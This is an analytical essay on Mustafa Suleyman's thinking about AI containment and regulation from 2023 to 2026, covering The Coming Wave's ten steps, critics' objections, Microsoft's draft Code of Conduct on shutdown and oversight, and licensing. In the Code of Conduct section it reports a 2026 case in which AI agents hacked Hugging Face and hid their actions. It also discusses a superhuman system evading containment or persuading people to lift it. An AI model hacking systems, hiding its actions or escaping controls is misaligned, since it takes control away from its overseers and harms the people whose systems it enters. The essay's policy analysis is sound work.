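# Mustafa Suleyman on AI containment and regulation, 2023 to 2026

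## What The Coming Wave meant by containment, and its ten steps

Mustafa Suleyman is a British technology executive who co-founded two artificial intelligence companies, DeepMind and Inflection AI, and has run Microsoft AI since March 2024. He started DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Google bought the company in 2014. He later served as Google's vice president for AI products and policy (Axios, *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, 2023). Inflection, which he co-founded in 2022, made a chatbot called Pi.

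Suleyman was still running Inflection, a start-up, when he and Michael Bhaskar, a writer and publisher, published *The Coming Wave* in September 2023. The book covers AI and synthetic biology (designing new organisms and redesigning existing ones). Suleyman, who narrates it in the first person, argues that both technologies are on course to spread beyond anyone's control, that this could end in disaster, and that society therefore has to learn to contain them. A long chapter near the end gives ten steps for doing so. Six months after the book came out, he was an executive at one of the companies whose conduct the steps would govern.

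### What the word covers

In their glossary, Suleyman and Bhaskar define containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". A chapter that the publisher excerpted in *From the Page* (2025) adds that this ability has to hold at every stage of development and deployment, and that it sometimes means preventing a technology from spreading. In this sense, containment applies to a whole technology, including who has it and how fast it spreads. Suleyman later used the word more narrowly, for limits on what a particular AI system can do.

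The opening chapter defines containment differently, as "an interlocking set of technical, social, and legal mechanisms". These mechanisms are the tools that might give society the power described in the glossary, which it either has or lacks. The distinction is useful because Suleyman is very doubtful about that power but fairly specific about the tools.

Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an extract from the book, compares containment to guardrails at many levels, strong enough in theory to stop a runaway catastrophe. He has a sealed box in mind only for extreme cases, such as an engineered pathogen or rogue malware. In *Containment for AI*, an essay for Foreign Affairs, Suleyman (2024) borrows the breadth of the American diplomat George Kennan's programme for containing the Soviet Union, but says the balance at stake is between people and their tools rather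 than between rival powers.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the historical pattern that nearly every foundational technology has become cheaper and easier to use, and has then spread. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and around 1,000 fifty years later. Carl Benz invented the first practical automobile in 1885 and had sold 69 cars eight years later; a little over a century on, the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines. Attempts to hold technologies back mostly failed. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containment*, a wiki summary of the book, gives examples that all failed in the long run: efforts against the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle (a weaving device), and the resistance of Tokugawa Japan and the Qianlong emperor of China to foreign technology.

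Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample. Suleyman replies that thousands of warheads remain in service, that new states keep trying to build them, and that the record of accidents and near misses is frightening, so he calls them "a very partial and uneasy exception". This reply seems a little hasty, because accidents show how dangerous the weapons are, whereas the premise is about spread, and after eighty years nuclear weapons are still neither cheap nor common. His own criteria explain the case better. He observes that a technology is harder to contain the more uses it has, and that a nuclear weapon has only one. Governments could ban CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, partly because cheaper and safer substitutes existed.

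AI and synthetic biology do badly by those criteria. Suleyman names four features that make them hard to contain. They are omni-use, meaning that people can turn them to almost any purpose, and they "hyper-evolve", improving very fast. They are asymmetric, so a small group can do disproportionate damage. They are also increasingly autonomous, able to operate without supervision. His example of asymmetry comes from a university seminar shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic. The speaker said that a DNA printer cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fitted on a bench, and concluded that one person could probably already kill a billion people. The audience grew uncomfortable, looked for reasons why this could not be true, and then went to dinner. Suleyman, who went along with them, calls this reaction "pessimism aversion", the habit of looking away from conclusions that seem too dark.

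Suleyman's next premise is that states compete, companies stand to make enormous sums, and researchers customarily publish what they find. Because these incentives all encourage development, he expects many governments and private groups to continue it regardless of the rules.

This leads to what he calls the dilemma. If the technologies spread unchecked, someone may use them for a cyberattack or an engineered pandemic on a scale that no state can absorb. If governments try to prevent this by force, they will need a surveillance state that watches everyone all the time. Suleyman and Bhaskar don't see stopping altogether as a way out, because they doubt that states or companies would give up such advantages unilaterally and they hold that technologically stagnant societies tend to collapse. That leaves a "narrow path" between openness and closure. Suleyman admits he is not always sure where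 the balance lies, but he leans toward restriction. In a passage that P2P Foundation quotes, he accepts that limiting proliferation will involve "real censorship" and says that "complete openness will push humanity off the narrow path". He took the same view of openly releasing future AI models in Wiblin's interview, *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*.

### Not possible, and yet it must be

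Chapter 1 is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and chapter 13 is titled "Containment Must Be Possible". Raspberry Pi Magazine's reviewer complained that Suleyman's solution is the same containment he dismissed at the start.

The titles make different kinds of claim, so they do not contradict each other. The first is a forecast that containment looks out of reach, given the history and the incentives. The second is about need. Both of the outcomes that await a society without containment are intolerable, so people have to act as though it can be achieved. Suleyman told Heuer (2024), in *AI and society*, that containment "looks almost impossible in many respects" and that the work should go on regardless. In the book he says he wants nothing more than to be proved wrong. But the need for containment is not evidence that it can be achieved. The reviewer is partly right, because nothing in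 the argument up to chapter 13 raises the odds of success, and the case that containment is feasible depends entirely on the ten steps.

### The ten steps

The steps run outward from computer code and DNA to international treaties.

1. Technical safety. Governments and companies pay for far more research into keeping AI and engineered organisms safe, an effort Suleyman likens to the Apollo moon programme. He wants companies to reserve a minimum share of their research budgets for it, to test advanced systems rigorously before release, and to build in what Publishers Weekly's *The Coming Wave* (2023) quotes as a "bulletproof off switch". It would hold back only systems that nobody has tested or nobody can turn off.

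2. Audits. Examiners get access to AI systems and attack them under controlled conditions to find out how they fail, a practice known as red teaming. Suleyman's reasoning is that safety measures achieve little if nobody can verify them. Developers lose some secrecy.

3. Choke points. Governments slow AI down by controlling inputs that very few firms supply, above all advanced chips. In a passage on Goodreads' *The Coming Wave Quotes* page, Suleyman notes that one American company, Nvidia, designs most of the leading AI chips and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of Nvidia's. Export controls are the usual instrument. They restrict who can build the most capable systems and how soon. Suleyman expects the delay to be partial and temporary, and wants to spend it on better defences and on passing laws.

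4. Makers. Critics of AI take jobs building it, and developers accept responsibility for designing controls in from the start. The step forbids nothing. It changes who is in the room.

5. Businesses. Founders, boards and shareholders adopt corporate structures that tie profit to a social purpose. Inflection was itself a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider the public good as well as its shareholders. What this limits is the pursuit of profit, and the company imposes the limit on itself. Suleyman told Heuer that he had found such change "incredibly difficult to push within established companies".

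6. Governments. States hire technical staff, build technology of their own, set standards, keep records of the harm that technology does, retrain workers and move taxation towards capital. They also require licences for the most sophisticated AI systems, which keeps unapproved developers out.

7. Alliances. States negotiate an equivalent of the nuclear treaties, and set up an international body to audit AI. This is the step that would bind governments themselves.

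8. Culture. Researchers and engineers report their failures promptly so that others can learn from them, and come to treat caution as part of the job. Any restriction is self-restraint.

9. Movements. The public demands contained technology and puts pressure on everyone else in the list. Suleyman's comparison is climate change, where in his view companies and governments moved only once ordinary people cared. A movement has no power to prohibit anything, though it can make prohibitions politically possible.

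10. The narrow path. All these groups keep their efforts consistent, so that the measures reinforce one another. Suleyman also calls this step "coherence". It restricts nobody directly and has no finishing date: containment, in words that Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman's The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* (2025) quotes, is "not a resting place".

The programme is milder than the word "containment" suggests. Choke points, alliances and the licensing part of the government step are restrictive. Audits are restrictive if somebody has the authority to act on a bad result. Technical safety, makers, culture and movements build capacity, as does most of what Suleyman asks of governments. The business step relies on voluntary limits, and the narrow path is coordination. The division also separates measures an AI company can take without anyone's permission, such as funding safety research,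 hiring its critics and publishing its failures, from those that need a state, such as export controls, licences and treaties.

Suleyman considers regulation essential but insufficient, although Publishers Weekly reported that it was his key to avoiding dystopia. He argues that it does not stop accidents or determined criminals, reach into an open research culture, replace the financial rewards, or remove states' strategic reasons for wanting the technology. Regulators also prepare only for what they can anticipate. For example, he expected the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, to leave gaps, and he notes that critics attacked it both for going too far and for not going far enough. China, he writes, regulates civilian AI more strictly than any Western country but puts no meaningful barriers in the way of military use. In the book he goes further, calling faith in regulation a case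 of pessimism aversion, a way to "shrug off the problem", as Business Monthly quotes him.

### Objections to the programme

Most reviewers accepted much of the book's account of the problem but objected to its solutions. In *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs found the case that containment is not possible compelling, but many of the proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". Their main example is the comparison of an international AI safety programme to Apollo. They borrow the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and raising people out of poverty. The moon landing was hard, but everyone could agree on what success would look like. They see an AI safety programme as a "wicked problem", the planners' term for a problem whose definition is disputed and which has no clean solution.

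The comparison with Apollo fits the design of a reliable off switch, which is an engineering task that more money and talent should help with. It fits less well when the aim is to get every developer in every country to install one, because that isn't an engineering problem. Suleyman partly concedes this when he says that the narrow path has no end, since Apollo had a definite goal.

Mitcham and Fuchs also object to the pronoun "we", which in the book refers variously to the authors, AI researchers, the West and all of humanity. Suleyman acknowledges the problem in the book, writing that "there is no functional 'we' here", and the purpose of his ninth step is to build one. That is an honest reply, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the other steps need collective action sooner than movements usually achieve it. The two reviewers wonder whether Suleyman, who sees the obstacles so clearly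 and proposes the plan anyway, is showing some pessimism aversion himself.

Joshua Huminski, in the Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* (2023), called the steps "generally sensible" but was pessimistic about their prospects. He thought a global convention on AI weapons very unlikely. The United States Congress could barely pass a budget and, the week he wrote, had no Speaker. He concluded that, in practice, governments may be able to contain only the damage, for example by helping workers after they lose their jobs.

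Suleyman argues that containment has to cover both the spread of AI and its harmful effects. Yet in the same essay he says AI will inevitably spread everywhere, as the printing press and the engine did. If so, Huminski's conclusion fits Suleyman's premises better than Suleyman's own does. The remaining questions between them are how long choke points can delay the spread and whether anyone will use the delay well, and neither man offers an estimate.

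Others were blunter about feasibility. In Air University's *The Coming Wave* review, Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force judged most or all of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of bureaucracy and cost. He also noted that Suleyman himself admits they are nearly impossible and offers the list to start a conversation. Paul Taylor, in the London Review of Books' *Llamas Pizzas Mandolins*, thought the risks were plausible but found it hard to see how the proposals could make progress.

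Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in their review of *The Coming Wave* for the American military journal Joint Force Quarterly, argue by contrast that Suleyman asks for too little. They say that he relies on the nation-state, and that no single state can contain a technology almost anyone will eventually be able to use. This is not quite fair, because his plan includes treaties and an international auditor. But the kind of treaties he describes would leave states sovereign, and Khooshabeh and Underwood think containment will require states to give up some sovereignty.

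## From containing a technology to controlling a system

The reviewers of *The Coming Wave* argued about whether a society can contain a technology. Since late 2025 Suleyman has mostly asked the narrower question of whether people can keep control of a particular AI system. He uses "containment" for both, so his remarks about one are easy to mistake for remarks about the other.

Two hypothetical models show how containing a technology differs from containing a system. Suppose a company builds a model that stays within whatever limits its operator sets and stops whenever the operator tells it to, and then publishes it for anyone to download. Each copy is a contained system, but the technology is not contained, because nobody can recall the copies and a terrorist can control one as well as a hospital can. Now suppose that only one laboratory in the world is licensed to run a certain model and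 guards it well, but finds that nobody can switch it off. The system is uncontained, and the technology is only partly contained. The authorities know who has it and have kept it from spreading, but they have lost the power to close it down, which the book's definition of containment also includes.

The book's sense of containment is more demanding because it covers both control over individual systems and control over who has them. Suleyman moved towards the narrower sense largely without giving up the book's argument, by talking more about controlling individual systems and less about the rest. However, he seems to have changed his mind about when AI itself becomes the danger.

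### Rogue AI as a distant problem

Suleyman used "containment" in the book's broad sense in an interview for Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), but that sense included preventing loss of control from the start. Axios reported at the time that he wanted AI contained "lest it slip free from human control".

In *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, Rob Wiblin's 2023 interview for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Suleyman said that AI pursuing an agenda of its own was not a problem with the language models of the day and would not be an issue for the next few years. He thought it would become a legitimate concern in eight, ten or twelve years, between 2031 and 2035, and that people should plan for it.

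Of the two imaginary models, Suleyman was plainly worried about the downloadable one in 2023. He told Wiblin that the main threat to the nation-state was "the proliferation of power" rather than the existence of very capable models. He said he was not among those who expect a model to get "out of the box", deceive its makers and rewrite its own goals, and he called that scenario a distraction. He had also found it useless to talk to policymakers about superintelligence, which they took for speculation, and he advised people to talk about misuse instead.

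He made an exception for two capabilities, autonomy and recursive self-improvement (an AI system using each improvement to itself to make the next one). He said he would step back from those when the time came.

Suleyman did not immediately change how he used the word "containment" after joining Microsoft in March 2024. In his interview with Heuer, published after the move, he still described it as "an overarching lock" made of engineering, ethical values, regulation and international collaboration. The narrower sense became prominent about twenty months into the job, when he started a team to build superintelligence. This delay is weak evidence against the simplest explanation of the shift, that he changed his vocabulary because he changed employers.

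### Humanist superintelligence and the "anti-goal"

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay of 6 November, Suleyman (2025) announced the team and said he would lead it. He described humanist superintelligence as extremely capable AI that works on specific problems, tends to focus on a single domain, has limited autonomy and remains subordinate to people.

The essay also has his most explicit definitions of "contain" and "align". To contain a system is to "secure and control" it, and to align it is to make it "care" enough about humans not to harm them. The book's glossary applied containment to technologies, while the essay applies it to a system that its designers intend to become smarter than they are and keep improving. Because that improvement could continue, he writes, people would have to contain and align the system "constantly, in perpetuity".

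The essay keeps some of the older sense of containment. Suleyman says that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part, and he mentions "bad actors" and "crazy garage tinkerers" as a further difficulty. He also wants a discussion of laws and some coordination between companies and governments. But he is mostly asking everyone to control what they build. The essay doesn't mention choke points or licences, the measures in the ten steps that would stop most people from building the technology.

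His view of the danger also changed. In 2023 he dismissed the idea of a model escaping during training. In 2025 he wrote that "we simply don't know what might emerge" from autonomous systems that keep improving, and that nobody he had met in any laboratory or policy job had a reassuring answer about how to guarantee safety. These positions are partly compatible, since in 2023 he was talking to Wiblin about training runs at the scale then planned, and his timetable always allowed for trouble later. But he had treated the subject as a distraction in 2023, and by 2025 he was calling it the urgent challenge of the century.

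In the same month as the essay, Suleyman called superintelligence an "anti-goal", although he heads a superintelligence team. He reconciles the two by rejecting only superintelligence that is unbounded, highly autonomous and able to improve itself without end. His team is meant to build a different kind, a series of specialised systems that he says pose "less severe" problems of alignment and containment. His main example is Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which solved 85% of the case challenges from the New England Journal of Medicine. He puts the best human doctors at about 20%.

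This removes the contradiction in the words, but it is less clear whether it answers the underlying objection that he is helping to build the thing he warns against. A system that only diagnoses illness does seem easier to control than one that can do anything, because it needs fewer permissions and its makers can list what it ought to be doing. But the essay defines superintelligence as performance far beyond the human level "across all conceivable activities", and by that definition a diagnostic system is a very good specialist tool rather than a superintelligence. The "less severe" claim is plausible if the team builds only such tools, though its name would then be misleading. The claim wouldn't apply to the more general system that the name describes.

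There are signs in the essay that the boundary is loose. The first application on his list, ahead of medicine and clean energy, is an AI companion for everyone that helps people learn, act and be productive, which is hard to tie to a specific domain. He calls MAI-DxO an orchestrator, software that directs other models, so a narrow task need not mean narrow models underneath. By December 2026, Suleyman was predicting in an onstage interview that models would outperform people on "many, if not most" digital knowledge-work tasks by 2028 at the latest, and he expected "incredible planners" with good judgement and taste (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*). He was talking about AI in general, not only Microsoft's, but he wasn't forecasting a future made up of systems limited to particular domains.

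Limits on autonomy support his case more than limits on subject matter. A system confined to biology could still do great harm if it could run experiments unsupervised, and a general-purpose system that needs approval for every action is fairly easy to stop. Suleyman wants both, and he presents the result as a hope. He also concedes that developers of less safe superintelligence may be able to move faster, which building bounded systems at Microsoft would not change.

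### The halt pledge and the order of work

In December 2025 Suleyman pledged that Microsoft would halt work on any system that might run away from human control. This turned the exception he had made for Wiblin into a company commitment and strengthened it somewhat, since the mere possibility of a runaway is enough to trigger it. It is hard to decide when that possibility is real. In the November essay he had asked how certain anyone could be of not losing control, "and who makes that assessment?", but had not answered. The pledge as he gave it leaves that assessment to the people building the system.

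In a January 2026 post on X, quoted in the news story *Microsoft AI CEO*, Suleyman argued that unless developers secure containment first, alignment amounts to "asking nicely". He complained that the industry was blurring the two, and said that nobody can steer what they can't control.

Suleyman's reasoning is sound up to a point. An aligned system behaves well because of how its makers trained it, and if the training failed in a way they didn't notice, nothing else would prevent harm. A restriction on what the system can reach works whatever its aims are, and engineers can test it more directly than they can test an aim. The argument is weakest for the case that most worries him, a system much more capable than its makers. Such a system might find a way around their restrictions or persuade someone to lift them, and the only protection left would be that it did not aim to do harm. Putting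 containment first is a good rule while containment works, but he hasn't shown that it would work for superintelligence.

### The Code of Conduct

In July 2026, a swarm of roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to hide what they had done. Suleyman called it "a warning shot" in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), and said AI labs should now coordinate. In 2023, he had put AI acting against its makers' wishes at least five years away. He told Dastin (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness*, that controlling a superintelligence would be the greatest challenge of the 21st century.

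Microsoft AI published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026, after five or six months of work. The draft is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Suleyman described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models.

Much of the draft Code concerns whose instructions a model should follow. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), a consultant's close reading of the draft, describes a chain of command with the Code at the top, followed by the policies of operators (the organisations and individuals who build products on Microsoft's models) and then the preferences of users. Anything a model finds in a web page, a file, tool output or a message from another AI system has no authority by default. This defends against prompt injection, in which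 an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read.

Under the Code's clauses on human control, a model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown. It must not obscure the record of its actions or hide information from human auditors, and Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, adds that it must keep its reasoning visible. Autonomous work needs an agreed stopping point, after which the model may not continue or restart without new authorisation. The model may not widen its own goals. If it hands part of a job to another AI system, that system must work under limits at least as strict and must also honour a shutdown. If a model can finish a task only by seriously violating the Code, it must leave the task unfinished. This last rule is the most relevant to the July hack, because an agent that puts success above everything else has a reason to get around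 whatever stands in its way.

*Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft is not yet training models on these principles. The company released the draft with a six-week consultation that ran until late October. It promised a revised version towards the end of the year to guide development in 2027 and beyond, and as of early December that deadline has not passed. Microsoft calls the document a "north star" and does not offer it as a guarantee of how its models perform today.

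The Code also covers only the models that Microsoft AI makes. Hennis points to the glossary, which excludes models from other developers, even those that Microsoft hosts or builds into its own products. His example is GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, which includes a Microsoft AI model called MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. The Code would apply to that model, but not to the rest of the product. If another company's model answers a programmer's question, that company decides what ban on resisting shutdown applies, if any. This is a large gap for containing a technology, but it would be unfair to expect a behavioural code to fill it, because a document about how models should act cannot settle who may have them.

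Much of the Code is alignment, which is surprising after the January post. A model that accepts shutdown because its makers trained it to is an aligned model, and if the training fails, the shutdown clause has no effect. In the January post's terms, Microsoft is asking nicely. Containment in the strict sense would be the switch itself, the restricted permissions and the isolated network. Parts of the draft help with these. It expects models to work with the minimum access they need, and auditors can't catch a problem in records that a model has scrambled. But Hennis advises companies deploying the models to treat the Code as evidence and not as a control, and that seems right. Microsoft itself states that the Code does not replace its safety, legal and governance processes, and containment of a system would have to come from those processes.

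Suleyman's disagreement with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also about control. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution that treats Claude's consciousness and moral status as open questions. Suleyman told Dastin that teaching a model it might deserve welfare would "make it a lot harder to turn it off". *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) describes an essay of 16 September in which he also objected to Anthropic's wish that Claude should feel free to refuse as a "conscientious objector".

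The objection to refusal looks weaker than the one about shutdown. Declining to help with a task is different from resisting shutdown, and Microsoft's draft requires a model to fail at a task rather than break the Code. The companies differ over the grounds for refusing, which are a written rule for Microsoft and something closer to the model's own judgement for Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). So both companies want models that people can stop. Suleyman claims that ideas about a model's moral status will make the training for this less reliable. He may be right, but this is a prediction about how one part of a model's training affects another, and settling it would take experiments on trained models.

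### "If we can't align it"

On 30 November 2026 Suleyman told Ina Fried of Axios, "If we can't align it, we should not build it." He said that in that case "we should stop entirely", because the work is meant to improve human wellbeing. International Business Times' *Microsoft AI chief* (2026) contrasts this with the view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible" and wants developers to slow down enough to steer safely.

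In his January post, Suleyman argued that developers should rely on containment before alignment. Ten months later, in his Axios remark, he seemed to make alignment a condition for building at all. A developer can follow both, because the post was about which to rely on first and the remark was about what must be achievable before anyone goes ahead. He had never said that containment was enough, and in his November 2025 essay he listed containment and alignment together as insufficient "basics". In the Axios remark, he stated a condition he already held more explicitly and attached a blunt consequence to failing it.

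Good containment lets researchers build a system they don't yet know how to align, keep it confined, and study it. Taken literally, the November rule forbids this, though Suleyman probably didn't mean it so strictly. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) says that Fried had asked how companies should keep AI aligned with human wellbeing, so his reference to alignment may have come from the question. Both that report and the International Business Times treat his answer as being about control. A week later, according to Lichtenberg, Suleyman named safety, alignment and containment together as the priority, saying, "I think it's the only thing that matters."

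Suleyman hasn't said what would count as being unable to align a system. A year before the Axios interview, he had written that nobody could offer a reassuring guarantee of safety. If alignment means having a guarantee, his rule would require Microsoft to stop now, but it is still building. He must therefore have a lower standard in mind, perhaps reasonable confidence after testing, and how much the rule restricts companies depends on how low that standard is. He also addressed the rule to companies, each of which would be judging its own models while its competitors carried on.

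## Licensing and regulation: what he asked of governments

In 2023 Suleyman wanted governments to decide who could build the most powerful AI models, and he did not want AI companies to be the only judges of their own models. He also asked for a ban on one use of AI, controls modelled on export restrictions to limit who could build it, and an international scientific panel. By September 2026 he was asking mainly for disclosure and common standards. These measures are all called regulation, but they differ in whom they bind and in what happens to a company that refuses to comply.

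| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Anyone who wants to build or run the systems it covers | A public authority, which can refuse or withdraw permission |
| Ban on a use | Everyone who might use AI for that purpose | Regulators and courts |
| Export-style limits on inputs | Sellers of chips and similar inputs, and so their customers | The government, through control of sales |
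| Disclosure to outside evaluators | Developers that agree to it, or all developers if a law requires it | Evaluators can report a problem, but somebody else has to act |
| Voluntary standards | Companies that sign up | The companies themselves, under public pressure |

These can overlap. A law could compel disclosure, for example, and a licence could oblige its holder to follow an industry standard.

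### Licences, chips and elections

A licence is first of all "an act of exclusion", as Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* puts it, because no one may carry on the activity without one. The authority can also attach duties to the licence. Brookings gives the example of the Ale Houses Act of 1552, in which the English Parliament required pubs to hold licences in order to control "abuses and disorders" in them.

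In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar proposed licences for the most sophisticated AI systems. When the book launched, Suleyman made the case to Axios by citing aircraft as an example of successful containment. He called them "unbelievably safe" and credited their safety to "an extremely strict licensing regime".

The comparison with aviation works well for the duties a licence imposes. Aviation authorities approve designs, airlines and pilots, and a plane that fails its checks stays on the ground. The comparison is less helpful for deciding what an AI examiner would check. Engineers have a good idea of what makes an aircraft fail, but nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose model, because users keep finding new things to do with it. Suleyman complains that regulators prepare only for what they can anticipate, and a licensing office would have the same problem. Aviation licensing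 also made flying safe without making it rare, so it is a good precedent for limiting a technology's harm but a poor one for limiting its spread, which containment in the book's sense also requires.

Suleyman told Axios that the thinking behind recent export controls against China could also apply at home, to limit who develops the most powerful AI. This would reach developers that a licensing office might miss, because even a company that avoids applying for a licence has to buy hardware to train a very large model. He also cited AI's dependence on hardware when he argued that people would be able to keep control of it, saying the technologies "are grounded in chips". Someone would still have to decide which companies could buy the chips and on what grounds, which would be close to licensing them.

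Licensing at least lets a government publish its criteria in advance. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained in July 2026 that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules, after abrupt export-control moves on Anthropic and OpenAI, as Stan (2026) reported in *Brad Smith: the US regulates AI with no clear rules*. Smith objected to how the government was using its power, which a company can do while still wanting the government to have that power.

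Suleyman told Axios that AI should be banned entirely in some situations, such as election campaigns. This was his only call for an outright ban. It would apply regardless of a model's capability, covering a basic chatbot as well as a frontier system. Deciding what counts as using AI would be difficult, since a campaign that writes to voters with ordinary office software may already be using it.

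Although Suleyman did not think AI was yet doing "any real harm", he would "rather we act too early and slow down some innovation" than see regulation delayed. But he also said that companies would be "welcoming government in" once their models were a hundred times larger than the frontier models of the day. The two remarks are compatible if governments write the rules before models reach that scale and start enforcing them when they do.

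In an October 2023 NPR interview published by Connecticut Public (2023), he appealed to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against very large harms before the evidence is complete. He said the moment required "strong governments and proactive intervention". He had told Axios that AI companies were already trying to follow the same principle, and gave their public benefit corporations as evidence, but he evidently didn't regard that as a substitute for government action.

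### Microsoft's position and the scientific panel

Microsoft supported licensing before Suleyman worked there. On 26 October 2023, in response to the British government's questions ahead of the UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) backed "a globally coordinated licensing regime" for the development and deployment of highly capable frontier models. Licence-holders and regulators would share information closely so that regulators could act quickly on anything that affected safety. Regulators could also check regularly whether the best available methods of finding and managing risks were working.

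This counts against the idea that Suleyman had to drop licensing to take the Microsoft job five months later. Companies do change their policies, but in 2023 Microsoft was asking for international coordination as well as licensing, which was at least as ambitious as his own proposal. Without such coordination, a developer could avoid a national licence by moving abroad.

Microsoft would also have found a licence fairly easy to get. It told the British government that it and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review frontier models before release, and had used it for GPT-4. A rule requiring such reviews would have been easier for Microsoft to meet than for a newcomer without the staff to carry them out. This is a reason to be careful about treating a large company's support for licensing as a sacrifice, though it is not an argument against the rule.

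In the same month, Suleyman was promoting an international body with no licensing power. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), a Financial Times essay he wrote with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, modeled the body on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The IPCC assesses climate research for governments and leaves the decisions to them. Suleyman and Schmidt argued that national measures "can only go so far" with a technology that is global by nature, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-Google CEO Wants World to Treat AI Like Climate Change*.

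*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) proposed a panel to assess and validate scientific evidence on AI safety. Its seven signatories included Schmidt and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. PYMNTS wrote that the panel would "oversee AI", which overstates its proposed role. The panel would bind nobody, so it doesn't belong under any of the five instruments, but it could help with several of them. For instance, a licensing authority has to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to need a licence, and it would be better to rely on independent scientists for that judgement than on the applicants.

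The comparison with climate science has a weakness. The IPCC can work from published research, but much of the evidence about a new AI model is inside the company that made it. An AI panel could assess only what companies let it see, so it would need some form of disclosure to do its job.

### Disclosure and common standards in 2026

Three years later, Suleyman asked for disclosure. In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Amodei then set out a plan for slowing development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted at a collaboration between laboratories. On 14 September, the day Microsoft AI published its draft Code of Conduct, Suleyman told Sebastian Herrera of Fortune that it was time to coordinate, and that "coordination means disclosing how capable your models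 are to responsible third parties".

He named four obstacles. Companies would have to find a neutral third party, define what embedding evaluators in a laboratory means, agree when to start, and settle the details with regulators. He said laboratories had suggested the idea for years. Legislation could seemingly solve all four problems, since a law can name the examiner, specify its access and set a date, while companies left to agree among themselves can discuss these points indefinitely.

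Amodei's plan went further on access, committing Anthropic to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access so they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Telling a third party how capable a model is would be a smaller step, because a company could do it while revealing little about how it guards the model. It would also fall short of the audits in Suleyman's own ten steps. Suleyman may have had something like those audits in mind when he spoke of embedded evaluation, but he explicitly asked only for disclosure.

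Later that week, on 18 September, he defended regulation in general, telling CNBC that it was not a nasty word and that everything of value had been through standards bodies involving industry, the public and Congress (Constantin 2026, *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*). The remark leaves unclear whether he wants binding rules. Standards are voluntary unless a legislature or regulator adopts them, but his mention of Congress suggests that he may want some of them to become law.

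Two days later he discussed China on CNN's Fareed Zakaria GPS. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Bloomberg, reported in *微软AI负责人：不应以中国AI进展为由反对监管* (2026) that he said Americans should not use China as an excuse for neglecting their own work on AI safety. He described regulation as a way to create shared norms and standards, and said it would not necessarily slow the industry.

That last point is a change of emphasis. In 2023 he was willing to slow some innovation to act early, but on CNN he suggested that regulation might not slow it at all. The two positions don't contradict each other, since only some rules cause delay.

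Suleyman's argument that China is a bad excuse for doing nothing is also much stronger for some measures than for others, and it doesn't settle how much a country should do. Telling an evaluator what a model can do takes little time and gives nothing to a foreign competitor, provided the evaluator keeps the information secure. A licensing authority that can refuse permission might delay a company for months, so the worry about falling behind carries more weight there. Anyone who wants licences has to show that the delay is worth the risk or get China to accept similar limits.

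Suleyman was defending the principle of regulation to an administration that had little interest in it. President Trump acknowledged on 13 September that AI needed some regulation, but he offered no specifics and blamed "negative forces" for warnings about the technology, PBS News reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The following weekend, according to 凤凰网, he promised in a social media post never to hinder the industry's growth. He also called fears of a catastrophic loss of control a hoax.

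### What became of the licence

Suleyman's requests in September 2026 were weaker than the one he made in 2023. According to Fortune, CNBC and CNN, he asked in interviews with them for disclosure, shared standards and clear limits on what models may do. Unlike a licensing requirement, none of these necessarily lets anyone outside a company stop it from building a model.

He doesn't seem to have rejected licensing either. He might still favour it but have judged that it had no chance under Trump, or he might have come to think that it would not work. Nothing he said in these interviews shows which. The News International reported that on 30 November he called for more safeguards and restrictions on AI models, and for more work to allow a measured pace of innovation. "Restrictions" could include a licence, but it could equally mean limits that companies put on their own systems.

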